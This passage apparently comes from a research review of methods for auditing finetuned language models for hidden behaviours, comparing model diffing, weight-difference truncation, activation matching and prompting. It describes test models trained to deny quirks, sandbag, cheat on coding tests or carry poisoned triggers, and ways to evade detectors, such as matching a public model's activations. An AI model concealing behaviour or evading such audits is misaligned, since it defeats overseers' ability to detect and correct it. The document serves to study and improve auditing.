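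| What GPT-5 received | Prompts allowed | Identified the broad aim | Graded 4 or 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The auditor without the lens also had the base model, so access to the base model alone can't explain the difference between 91% and 39%. But this auditor saw only text, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done with both models' next-token probabilities.

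The 91% figure is also for a fairly easy target. For the models with false facts, the auditor only had to name the subject, such as baking. To get a higher grade, it had to name particular facts, such as the false advice to bake at 450 degrees.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can predict those documents better by representing baking on every input.

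To test this, they ran three finetuned models on their own training data and replaced the component of each model's internal state that lies along the average difference with the base model's. All three then predicted the training data less well. Two of them, Qwen and Llama, became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the component came from overfitting. The result for the third, Gemma, was unclear because replacing other components also disrupted the model.

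This explanation makes the lens less promising for real audits. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of training on many subjects at once, which is how companies finetune chat models. The traces of narrow training also mostly disappeared when they mixed enough unrelated text into the training data. They warn that narrowly finetuned test models may be poor stand-ins for models trained more broadly.

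The comparison can also use a model from before the immediate predecessor. The researchers compared some of the models that had learned false facts with the version from before any chat training. The auditor did about as well, even though the difference now included everything the model had learned in chat training.

None of the 33 models had learned a decision rule like the car buyer's. Every example in the car buyer's training describes a car and ends in "yes" or "no", so the examples all share car advertisements, but not whether the car is used. If the overfitting explanation is right, the auditor would probably learn from the lens that the training was about cars, but not which field decides the answer.

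### Comparing logits

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the two models' logits instead of their activations. Minder and Dumas worked on this method too. For each possible next token v after a piece of text x, the auditor computes

d(v, x) = finetuned model's logit for v − base model's logit for v

By default, the auditor runs both models on 1,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first 30 positions in a sample, the auditor records the 100 tokens whose logits finetuning raised most. The result is the set of tokens that appear most often on these lists. A token whose logit finetuning raises slightly everywhere can rank first even if the model would almost never write it.

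Kocher and colleagues compared their method with the activation difference lens on models that had learned false facts from training data mixed with varying amounts of unrelated text. Their method found more relevant tokens at every mixture, and GPT-5 described the finetuning more accurately with these tokens than with the lens results.

They also tried it on a model trained to believe 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. The model was then trained to hide those beliefs. The top tokens related to at least a third of the claims. For example, "chocolate" matches the claim that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. "Kotlin", a programming language, matches the claim that reward models penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code, but the token reveals only the subject of that rule. The researchers could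 match tokens to claims because they had the list of claims, whereas an auditor would have to guess what "Kotlin" meant and test the guess.

The choice of text also matters when a behaviour is conditional. One claim was that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word, and colour tokens appeared when the models read Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor of the car buyer should therefore include car advertisements in the sample, preferably for both used and new cars.

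### Amplifying the difference while the model writes

Brzozowski and colleagues use the two models' probabilities to generate text. Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, gives each possible next token the score

(1 + β) · log p(finetuned) − β · log p(base)

where β sets how strongly to amplify the difference. Suppose finetuning raised the probability of "cake" from 0.1% to 2% and left "time" at 10%. With β = 1, the score is the logarithm of the finetuned probability squared divided by the base probability. "Cake" was a fifth as probable as "time" in the finetuned model, but is now four times as probable. To keep the text sensible, the method considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the finetuned model.

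The auditor leaves out the chat format and starts the text with nothing or with an almost empty prefill, such as "The" or "In". A prefill such as "I recommend used cars because" would itself supply the finding.

The researchers generated 50 texts from each of 20 finetuned models, and a language model summarised each set. A grader then scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for specific facts, such as names and numbers. The summaries averaged 4 or more for 16 of the models. The activation difference lens averaged 2.42, scored lower than this method on 19 of the 20 models, and took about 170 times as long.

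The training documents for these models stated the facts, so there was wording to recover. No training example for the car-buying model stated the rule "yes if used". At best, the method might make that model write out something like its training examples, and the auditor would still have to infer the rule from them. Even that might fail if the operator had trained the model to predict only the answers, not the car descriptions.

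### Keeping only the largest part of the weight difference

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* works directly on D. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction, v, in the incoming state and adds to the output along one direction, u, with strength σ. Rank truncation keeps only the first part of each matrix and adds it back to the base model.

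The idea came from the test models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which first learned a behaviour and then learned to deny it. In many of the weight differences, one part was much larger than the others. The write-up suggests that the largest part might contain the behaviour and the smaller ones the denial, so deleting the smaller ones would make the model admit to the behaviour. It calls this speculative and notes that there is no strong theoretical reason to expect training to separate the two so neatly.

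One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. When asked to confess a quirk, the full model said in general terms that it sometimes hedges too much. After truncation, it came close to stating the condition. It said it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this with different personas.

In the full test, the truncated models answered 15 such requests, and GPT-5 used the answers to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

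| How the model learned its behaviour | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| From documents describing the behaviour | 85–98% |
| From conversations showing the behaviour | 18–38% |

The success rate in the second row is no better than that of ordinary prompting, which succeeds about 40% of the time on these models. Truncation can at best undo the models' training to deny their behaviour. Before that training, the models that learned from conversations admitted to the behaviour only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for those that learned from documents. The car buyer learned from examples, so its results would probably be closer to the second row.

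The method also did badly on behaviours that depend on context, despite the example above. On the model with 52 false beliefs, keeping one part revealed none of them, and keeping three parts revealed three. All these models had low-rank adapters. The write-up leaves open whether truncation works after finetuning all the weights.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) pairs rank truncation with a black-box method, adversarial decoding. Like contrastive decoding diffing, this method amplifies the difference between the finetuned model's logits and those of a reference model. It is meant to bring out tokens that finetuning has made too unlikely to appear in normal sampling. On AuditBench, it matched rank truncation without access to the weights. It also worked without the base model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

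### Training another model to imitate the suspect

An auditor without the base model can try to build a substitute. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume to be clean. It may be the suspect's ancestor or just a relative. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, by reducing

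Σ ‖ reference's state − suspect's state ‖²

summed over the layers and averaged over the prompts. The reference should learn how the suspect normally works, but not a behaviour that none of the training prompts triggered. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and looks for those on which their activations still differ. Unlike the limited-parameter finetuning of Kane and colleagues, this leaves the suspect unchanged.

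One suspect quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts on ordinary subjects, none of which included the trigger. The prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and those expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. An auditor who noticed both could guess that the condition combines the two. These scores are more useful for finding a rule than a list of related words, because they point to the inputs that trigger the behaviour.

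The method also ranked relevant groups well above chance for seven other models with hidden triggers. It did well on a model that deliberately fails tests and on one trained to cheat at coding tasks, but was weaker on political censorship in two Chinese models. For DeepSeek-7B, one of the two, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was relevant.

Developers who know about the method might train a model to keep its activations close to those of a public model. In a test on the Harry Potter model, the strongest version of this attack lowered the Harry Potter prompts to 86th place out of 518, but the model then produced its quotation in only 13% of the cases where it should have.

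Some of these results depend on the choice of prompts, because the researchers deliberately added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. A trigger such as a random string of characters has no related subjects to lead the auditor to it. The method also can't find a behaviour that the ordinary prompts already trigger, because the reference learns it too.

This last limit might be useful with the car buyer. Suppose its rule is "yes if used" with a rare exception for white BMWs, and the auditor trains the reference on car advertisements that happen to include no white BMWs. The reference would learn the main rule but not the exception, so white BMWs might stand out when the auditor compares the two models. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it could find rare exceptions that random questions usually miss.

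### Finding a poisoned task

*Localize-and-Detect* directly compares output probabilities with internal states. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea made 108 finetuned models, using a few poisoned examples in each to attach unwanted content to one task. One model, for instance, was meant to add "The next year is 1997." when writing a turn in a dialogue. The auditor has a list of 141 tasks but doesn't know which one is poisoned or what the unwanted content is.

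First, the method looks for tasks on which finetuning changed the model's predictions most. Both models read the same prompt and the same continuation. At each token of the continuation, the method compares their next-token distributions p and q using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p · log(p/m) over all tokens, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same. The method averages this divergence for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

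The researchers then tried several internal signals instead, comparing either the average states at the last layer or the average outputs of the last attention layer. The table shows how often the poisoned task was among the top three.

| What the auditor compared | Models (out of 108) |
|---|---|
| All next-token probabilities | 73 |
| Only the five most likely tokens, plus the total for the rest | 76 |
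| All next-token probabilities, with as few prompts as the internal signals | 66 |
| Attention outputs | 29 |
| Last-layer states | 25 |
| Either internal signal, measured against clean finetuned models | 108 |

Picking three tasks at random would succeed for only about two models, so the internal signals contained information. But these signals were simple, and a better measure of the internal states might have succeeded more often.

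The perfect score in the last row required clean models finetuned on the same task. An auditor who doesn't know which task is poisoned would have trouble choosing what to train them on. On three tasks, the researchers also finetuned models on the correct answers, and the signal based on attention outputs ranked those tasks first as well. It identified a task the model was trained on, whether or not the training was harmful, so the perfect score doesn't show that the signal detects poisoning.

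To find the unwanted content, the method generates answers to the three tasks from both models and looks for words or phrases that recur in the finetuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. If one recurs in at least 60% of the answers, the method reports poisoning. The whole procedure named the correct task for 56 of the 108 models. Many of the others had hardly learned the poisoned behaviour, and the procedure found 45 of the 53 models that produced the unwanted content at least 60% of the time. It wrongly reported poisoning in one of 30 clean models.

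The list of tasks has to include the poisoned one. When the researchers removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

### What the base model adds and what the internals add

To measure what the base model contributes, one can remove it and leave everything else the same. Brzozowski and colleagues did this by setting β to zero, so that the text came from the finetuned model alone. These are average scores out of 5 over the five sets of false facts, with the means for the lens and for both models calculated from the paper's individual results:

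| What the auditor used | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference lens | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Almost empty prefills, finetuned model only | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Almost empty prefills, probabilities of both models | At least 4.4 | About 3.3 |

With the small model, most of the success came from the prefills, which need neither the base model nor access to the internals. With the larger model, the auditor learned little until they subtracted the base model's probabilities.

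In *Localize-and-Detect*, the base model mainly prevented false alarms. Without comparing against it, the search for recurring phrases detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models when the researchers supplied the right task, but raised an alarm in 96 of 430 tests on clean models. With the comparison, the search detected 64 and raised no false alarms. Phrases that are normal for a task recur in the base model's answers too, so the comparison removes them.

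The base model can help even when the auditor sees only text. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that when the change in behaviour was subtle, agents that could question two models did better than agents that could question only one. The two-model agents failed to find the secret behaviour that a test model was trained to have, though they found other differences. The post attributes this failure to the test model.

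The best evidence for white-box access is that the auditor with the lens scored 91% and the one without it scored 39%, since both could question the base model. But Kocher and colleagues then got better results than the lens from logits alone. The auditor that scored 39% therefore seems to have lacked information that is missing from sampled text but available in the output probabilities. Adversarial decoding and rank truncation support the same conclusion, because they performed equally well and only truncation used the weights. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) likewise found that a method based on a language model did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders.

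Activation-matched finetuning might be an exception. Its main experiments compare it with a random ranking, so they don't show whether a reference trained to match the suspect's output probabilities would find the same prompts. The same doubt applies to the perfect score in *Localize-and-Detect*, because the main comparison didn't measure next-token probabilities against clean finetuned models.

In these experiments with narrow finetuning, most of the demonstrated gain came from having the base model and seeing both models' probabilities. An auditor who can get only one more kind of access should probably ask for next-token probabilities from the earlier checkpoint rather than activations from the current one.

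## Judging whether internal access added anything

Suppose an auditor asks a car-buying model about ten cars, computes gradients for the same ten, and correctly reports that the rule is "yes if used". Ten answers are usually enough to find a one-field rule, so the auditor would probably have reached the same conclusion without the gradients. Crediting the gradients anyway is the error Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder.

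To find out what the tool contributed, someone has to repeat the audit without it. The repeat has to be a good black-box audit, because a careless one makes any tool look useful.

### The most a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain from a white-box tool. Let D be the transcript, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. The auditor has to predict the model's answer Y, "yes" or "no", to a new input X. Acc\*(D, V) is the highest accuracy that any method of prediction could reach using D and V, averaged over the models and inputs the auditor might face. Then

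0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. Its unit here is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

The gain can't be negative, because an ideal predictor could ignore W. To derive the upper limit, suppose the probability of "yes" is p without the tool's output and q with it. The best prediction is the more probable answer, which is correct with probability

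max(p, 1 − p) = ½ + |p − ½|

The same holds for q. The tool therefore raises the chance of a correct prediction by |q − ½| − |p − ½|, which is never more than |q − p|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that difference:

|q − p| ≤ √( ½ · KL(q ‖ p) ), where KL(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The average of KL(q ‖ p) over all cases equals the conditional mutual information. Since the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, this gives the limit.

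If a tool adds 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, so the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. How much of this an ideal predictor would actually gain depends on how certain it was beforehand. In these two invented cases, the tool's output is equally likely to raise or lower the probability of "yes":

| Probability of "yes" without the tool | With the tool | Information (nats) | Upper limit on the gain | Actual gain |
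|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% or 40% | 0.020 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 90% | 100% or 80% | 0.075 | 19 points | 0 |

In the second case, the tool provides almost four times as much information but doesn't improve the predictions, because "yes" remains the best guess whatever the tool outputs.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information in a real audit, because that requires knowing the probability of every possible rule. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what the comparison should hold constant. If two auditors have different transcripts or explanations, a difference in their accuracy can't safely be attributed to W.

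### Gains that aren't new information

The theorem applies only to ideal predictors. A real auditor overlooks patterns in the answers, so a tool can help without supplying new information. Suppose a tool lists how often the model said "yes" to used cars and to new ones. The transcript already contains those counts, but an auditor who hadn't noticed the pattern would do better with the list. If the list came from a white-box tool, the improvement would look like evidence that internal access had helped.

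Pando's results suggest that this may explain part of RelP's success. The tree vote, in which random decision trees that fit the ten answers vote on each new case, uses only the transcript. These are the held-out accuracies, in per cent:

| | Trained without reasons | Trained on true reasons | Trained on false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with the answers alone | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.1 with RelP scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
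| RelP's gain over the answers alone | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Tree vote | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with prefilled explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |

For models trained on false reasons, RelP beat GPT-5.1 alone by 3.7 points but the tree vote by only 0.2. GPT-5.1 alone evidently missed some of the information in the ten answers, and RelP may have helped mainly by pointing it towards patterns already in them. For models trained on true reasons, prefilling beat RelP by 2.4 points. RelP had a clearer lead only for models trained without reasons, where it beat the tree vote by 2.6 points. Even this lead is uncertain, because each of the two averages has a margin of error of about two points.

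The tree vote is a demanding baseline, though, because it starts out knowing that the rule is a shallow decision tree.

RelP does seem to provide new information about which fields matter. Its field F1 was 4.9 to 10.4 points higher than the tree vote's in the three groups. An ideal predictor could probably use some of that information to make better predictions. One way to test this would be to give the RelP scores to the tree vote, so that trees testing high-scoring fields count for more. Zhong and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this combination.

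The theorem also takes the transcript as given. If gradients on the first car suggest that the car's condition matters, an auditor who can choose questions will ask about condition next and get a more informative transcript. The theorem puts no limit on this benefit of internal access, and Pando excludes it by fixing the questions.

### A fair comparison

To measure what a white-box tool adds, one can run two versions of the audit as follows:

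1. Give both auditors the same questions and answers. Otherwise the auditor with the tool may do better just because it had a more informative transcript.
2. Give both the same budget, and state what the budget covers. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, allowed their auditor 15 turns and charged two of them for each white-box readout, so the auditor had to give up some questions to use a tool.
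3. Use the same auditor with the same instructions. In Pando, GPT-5.1 received one fixed prompt, and only the tool's output changed.
4. Compare the tool with the strongest black-box method available, and put as much effort into tuning that method as into tuning the tool.
5. Repeat each audit several times.
6. Score the recovered rules on new inputs that neither auditor has seen.

If the auditors can choose their own questions, the first step no longer applies, but the budget matters even more. The comparison then measures whether internal access improves the whole audit, rather than whether the tool's output contains new information. Both are worth knowing, and a tool could do well on one and badly on the other.

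It also helps to run the tool on the base model and give the auditor that output instead. If the auditor does just as well, the tool isn't detecting anything that finetuning added.

### How much repeated runs differ

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the Pando experiment and ran the RelP auditor five times on the same car-buying model. The model's rule tests miles per gallon, interior and horsepower.

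| Run | Fields in the reported rule | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interior, price | 76% |
| 2 | Interior, price, miles per gallon | 87% |
| 3 | Interior, condition, drivetrain | 47% |
| 4 | Miles per gallon | 57% |
| 5 | Interior, price | 77% |

The differences come from GPT-5.1, which can write a different rule each time it reads the evidence. No run found all three fields, and none mentioned horsepower. Someone who ran the audit once might conclude that RelP works well on this model or that it does no better than guessing. On a model whose rule tests only the car's year, all five runs found the rule and scored 100%.

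To address this, Wang and colleagues ran every audit five times, dropped the highest and lowest scores, and averaged the other three. For the model in the table, this gives 70%. They note that this method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Averages over many models are much more stable than single scores. The five scores have a standard deviation of about 16 points. If all 240 models in one of Pando's groups varied that much, the variation would typically shift the group's average by only about one point. But an auditor of a deployed model usually has just one model to examine, so a single run could be badly misleading. The auditor can instead collect the rules from several runs, test them all on new questions and keep the best one. That rule should be scored on another set of questions, because the best of five scores is partly luck.

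### Four teams and a hidden objective

Supporters of internal access often cite an audit by human teams. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three teams found it. The team that failed was the one without access to the model's internals or training data.

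The unsuccessful team lacked the training data as well as the internals, so this result doesn't show that the other teams succeeded because of the internals. Searching the training data might have been enough to find the objective, just as reading the labelled examples would probably be enough to find the car buyer's rule. Only one team lacked both, so its failure could also be due to luck or skill. Even if access had no effect and exactly one of four equally skilled teams failed, the team without access would be the one to fail 25% of the time.

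Separating the effects of the two kinds of access would require giving some teams the weights without the data and others the data without the weights. This is hard to do with people, who can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents audit the same model.

Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a more direct case. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. A deliberate wrong answer can look just like a mistake.

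### Getting models to reveal secrets

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared black-box and white-box access on three kinds of secret. Some models had a secret word, such as "gold", and gave hints about it. Another followed an instruction in its prompt, written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, but wouldn't reveal it. Others had learned from examples whether the user was a man or a woman, and gave advice to match while saying they didn't know.

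A small language model acted as the auditor and tried to name the secret from a single exchange. In one test, the exchange was an ordinary question, such as a request for a hint. In the other, the question demanded the secret directly, and the model usually refused. These are the success rates in per cent, except that the hidden instruction has a score for how similar the auditor's best guess was to the real instruction:

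| | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, exchange alone | 42 | 24 | 52 |
| Ordinary questions, best white-box tool | 85 | 49 | 85 |
| Ordinary questions, same tool run on the base model | 30 | 27 | 50 |
| Direct demands, exchange alone | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Direct demands, best white-box tool | 4 | 52 | 87 |
| Direct demands, best black-box method | 7 | 97 | 98 |

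On ordinary questions, white-box tools helped with all three secrets, while the base model's internals helped little or not at all. The tools therefore detected something that finetuning had added, but the auditor may not have needed the internals to find the secrets. The models that kept a secret word were trained on hints meant to be enough to identify it. The auditor was a model with only 4 billion parameters, so the rise from 42% to 85% may be largely because it was bad at working out the word from the hints.

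The hidden instruction is a clearer example of a gain without new information. The exchange already contained the whole secret in Base64, which anyone can easily decode with a free program, so the white-box tools would have added nothing for an ideal predictor. Cywiński and colleagues deliberately chose an auditor that couldn't decode Base64.

The results on gender are the best evidence that the tools helped. The ordinary questions were on subjects such as posture and sleep, where the user's gender rarely affects the answer. The auditor did little better than guessing when it saw only the exchange, but it was right 85% of the time when it also had descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. The model's activations therefore contained information that was largely missing from its answers.

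Prompting could also reveal this information. The most successful black-box method has the model write the user's next message, starting with words such as "For your information, I am:". The model has learned to withhold this information when it writes as the assistant, but apparently not when it writes as the user. With this method, the auditor named the right gender 98% of the time, so any other tool could improve accuracy by at most two percentage points.

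The black-box methods had one advantage in the comparison on direct demands. They gave the auditor a second reply from the model, whereas the readout tools had only the original exchange, in which the model had usually refused. A model may be able to refuse without using its secret, in which case its activations reveal little about it. A fairer comparison would run the white-box tools on the second reply as well. Cywiński and colleagues tried one combination of the two approaches, adding random noise to the activations during a prefilled reply. It did no better than the prefill alone on gender and slightly worse on the hidden instruction.

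Their results also show how easily a weak baseline can make a white-box tool look good. Before choosing a prefill for the gender secret, they tried ten on a separate set of questions. All ten were meant to elicit much the same thing, but their success rates ranged from 45% to 88%. Compared with the worst prefill, the sparse autoencoder's 87% would have seemed to show a large advantage for internal access.

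No method worked well on the secret word when the auditor demanded it directly. Training had made the English word very unlikely to appear, and prefills did better when the auditor used them to ask for the word in another language. White-box tools had done much better on this secret in an earlier draft of the paper, but Cywiński and colleagues found those results unrealistic because the models' narrow training had biased their activations towards the secret. The tools' advantage mostly disappeared after the researchers added unrelated conversations to the training data.

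### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues compared black-box and white-box access on the 56 AuditBench models, which cover 14 hidden behaviours. For each behaviour, two models learned from documents and two from conversations. One model in each pair had weaker training against confessing, which used only replies that don't confess. The other had stronger training, which also penalised confessions.

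The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on every model.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
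|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's messages, or plain text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues call the versions with a helper model "scaffolded". The helper writes varied prompts, runs the audited model on them and returns the results to the agent. Adding the helper raised the success rate of text completion by about 23 points without giving the agent any further access to the model, so an auditor's success can depend a great deal on how it uses its access.

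The five white-box tools had mixed results. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned from documents, but left it at about 34% on those that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points.

Steering towards honesty accounts for much of this poor average, because it made the agent less successful almost everywhere. The other four white-box tools average roughly three points above plain chat across all 56 models, and about 11 points above it on the easiest group. They are still far behind the helper-model tools.

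The comparison between those tools and the white-box ones isn't completely fair, though. The agent's budget covered only the text it wrote, so a helper model could send many extra prompts without using any of the budget. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read the model's activations on the same 50 general prompts. If a behaviour appears only in a particular context, those activations may contain no trace of it. A fairer test would let the helper model choose prompts for the white-box tools as well.

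The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

### When a useful tool doesn't help the auditor

A tool's output can contain the answer without making the auditing agent any more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they had another model judge whether a tool's output alone contained enough evidence to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test made little difference to the agent's success.

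One reason is that the agent never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it tended to choose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent. Models that the agent steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it tested suspicions from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Agents without Petri hardly ever raised these suspicions.

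Sometimes the agent saw the evidence but didn't understand it. One model secretly cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found a feature closely related to this behaviour, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never checked whether the model was cheating on the tests. The agent also misunderstood black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described another model becoming steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent took this for flattery.

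A white-box tool helped when it gave the agent a topic to ask about. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone brings up specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one run out of 16. With the sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. The theorem's limit wouldn't apply to this gain, since the tool mainly helped by improving the transcript.

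A difference between one success and eight is unlikely to be chance for a model chosen in advance. But AuditBench includes 672 comparisons between a tool and plain chat, each on a single model, so a few differences of this size could arise by luck. The activation oracle's 14 successes on the same model are much harder to explain by luck. Prefilling and text completion with a helper model each succeeded 15 times, so the agent didn't need the model's internals for this behaviour either.

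None of the white-box tools helped with the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When a helper model had the audited model write users' messages, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on one version and 15 of 16 on another. Many of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, as people in the training conversations had. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies.

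Wang and colleagues tested white-box tools in a setting closer to ordinary use. They trained 163 medical models with a bias about patients' race, gender or age, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Their auditor could question each model and read its reasoning, and in some runs could also use one of three white-box tools. All three tools helped with the racial bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the auditor's average score for the age bias by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

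This result may be surprising, because the models mentioned the racial bias in 79% of the relevant reasoning and the age bias in only 9%, so internal access had more to add for age. A tool that works only when the bias already shows in the model's reasoning isn't much use to an auditor who suspects concealment.

### The disagreement about internal access

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need internal access because black-box auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. AuditBench's hardest models give some support to this argument, since even the best prompting tools hardly improved on plain chat. Many of the black-box successes relied on the model having learned secrecy only in its usual role, so it revealed its secret when it wrote as the user or completed a document. A developer could train a model to keep its secret in those formats too, and black-box auditors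 would then have to find some other weakness.

White-box access also lets auditors do much more than read activations. None of AuditBench's 13 set-ups let the agent finetune the model or attach an adapter to it. Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter, and most of the same models then described their behaviour at least some of the time. That result isn't directly comparable with the agent's success rates, because the agent had to name the behaviour within a single investigation. But it suggests that poor results for readout tools are weak evidence against giving auditors the weights.

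The sceptics' best evidence is that most readout tools failed even under Pando's favourable conditions. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which struggle there are unlikely to solve real audits. Narrow finetuning often leaves traces that should make a planted behaviour easier to read from the activations, yet prompting still did better in most of these comparisons.

However, real audits would also be harder for black-box methods, so the failure of white-box tools on easy models doesn't settle which approach would do better on hard ones. That depends on which approach loses more of its usefulness as models get better at concealment. In AuditBench, both lost most of the advantage they had on the easiest models. White-box tools went from helping to slightly hurting, while text completion with a helper model reached 86.6% on the easiest group but did little or no better than plain chat on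 the hardest.

The two sides also differ over what an audit should deliver. If the aim is to predict a model's answers, prompting takes little effort and is often enough, and the results so far give little reason to require access to the weights. If the auditor has to show how the model reaches its answers, or that it doesn't use a patient's race at all, even perfect predictions on a test set would not be enough. None of the comparisons in AuditBench or in Cywiński and colleagues' study scored that kind of claim.

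A more direct test of the disagreement would use models that resist the best available prompting. One group of auditors would get the weights and permission to finetune, and the other would get the same time and computing power to spend on more prompts. Both groups would have the same access to the training data, so that a difference in access couldn't explain the result, as it might in the study with four teams.

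## Checking the models on which auditing methods are tested

Zhong and colleagues kept a car-buying model only if it followed its rule more than 95% of the time. Two models that pass this check can still give very different results in an audit. If an auditor prefills the response with "yes, because", one model may name the field it uses while the other writes nothing. Prompting would then look useful only on the first model, even though both follow the same rule.

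Training can also make white-box tools look better than they are, because narrow finetuning often leaves easily readable traces in the activations.

Wang and colleagues reviewed what 11 earlier studies had measured about their test models. All 11 reported how reliably the models showed the planted behaviour. Four partly reported whether the models could still hold an ordinary conversation, and none did so fully. AuditBench, which supplied much of the evidence against white-box tools, reported only how reliably its models showed the planted behaviour.

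### Measuring the damage

Wang and colleagues compare each test model with its base model on four more scores. They measure knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and chat ability with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies to 80 questions.

To score natural reasoning, they have both models solve the same maths problems and keep those that both got right. A judge model studies some solutions from each and then guesses which model wrote a new one. If the judge is right a share d of the time, the score is

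natural reasoning = 2 × (1 − d), up to a maximum of 1

A judge that can only guess gives the test model a score of 1, while a judge that is always right gives it 0.

The last score, for activation traces, is the share of words from the activation difference lens that are unrelated to the finetuning.

### Retraining Pando's models

Wang and colleagues took 80 of Pando's car-buying models that had learned to answer without giving reasons, 20 at each tree depth. They trained a new version of each from the same base model, with the same rule, adapter size and number of examples, but with a different training objective.

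Pando's original models came from supervised finetuning, which makes the correct answer more probable. For the new versions, Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives the model a preferred and a rejected answer and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. If the correct answer is "yes" and each answer is a single token, the basic DPO loss is

loss = −ln σ( β · (Δ − Δ₀) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e to the power −z)

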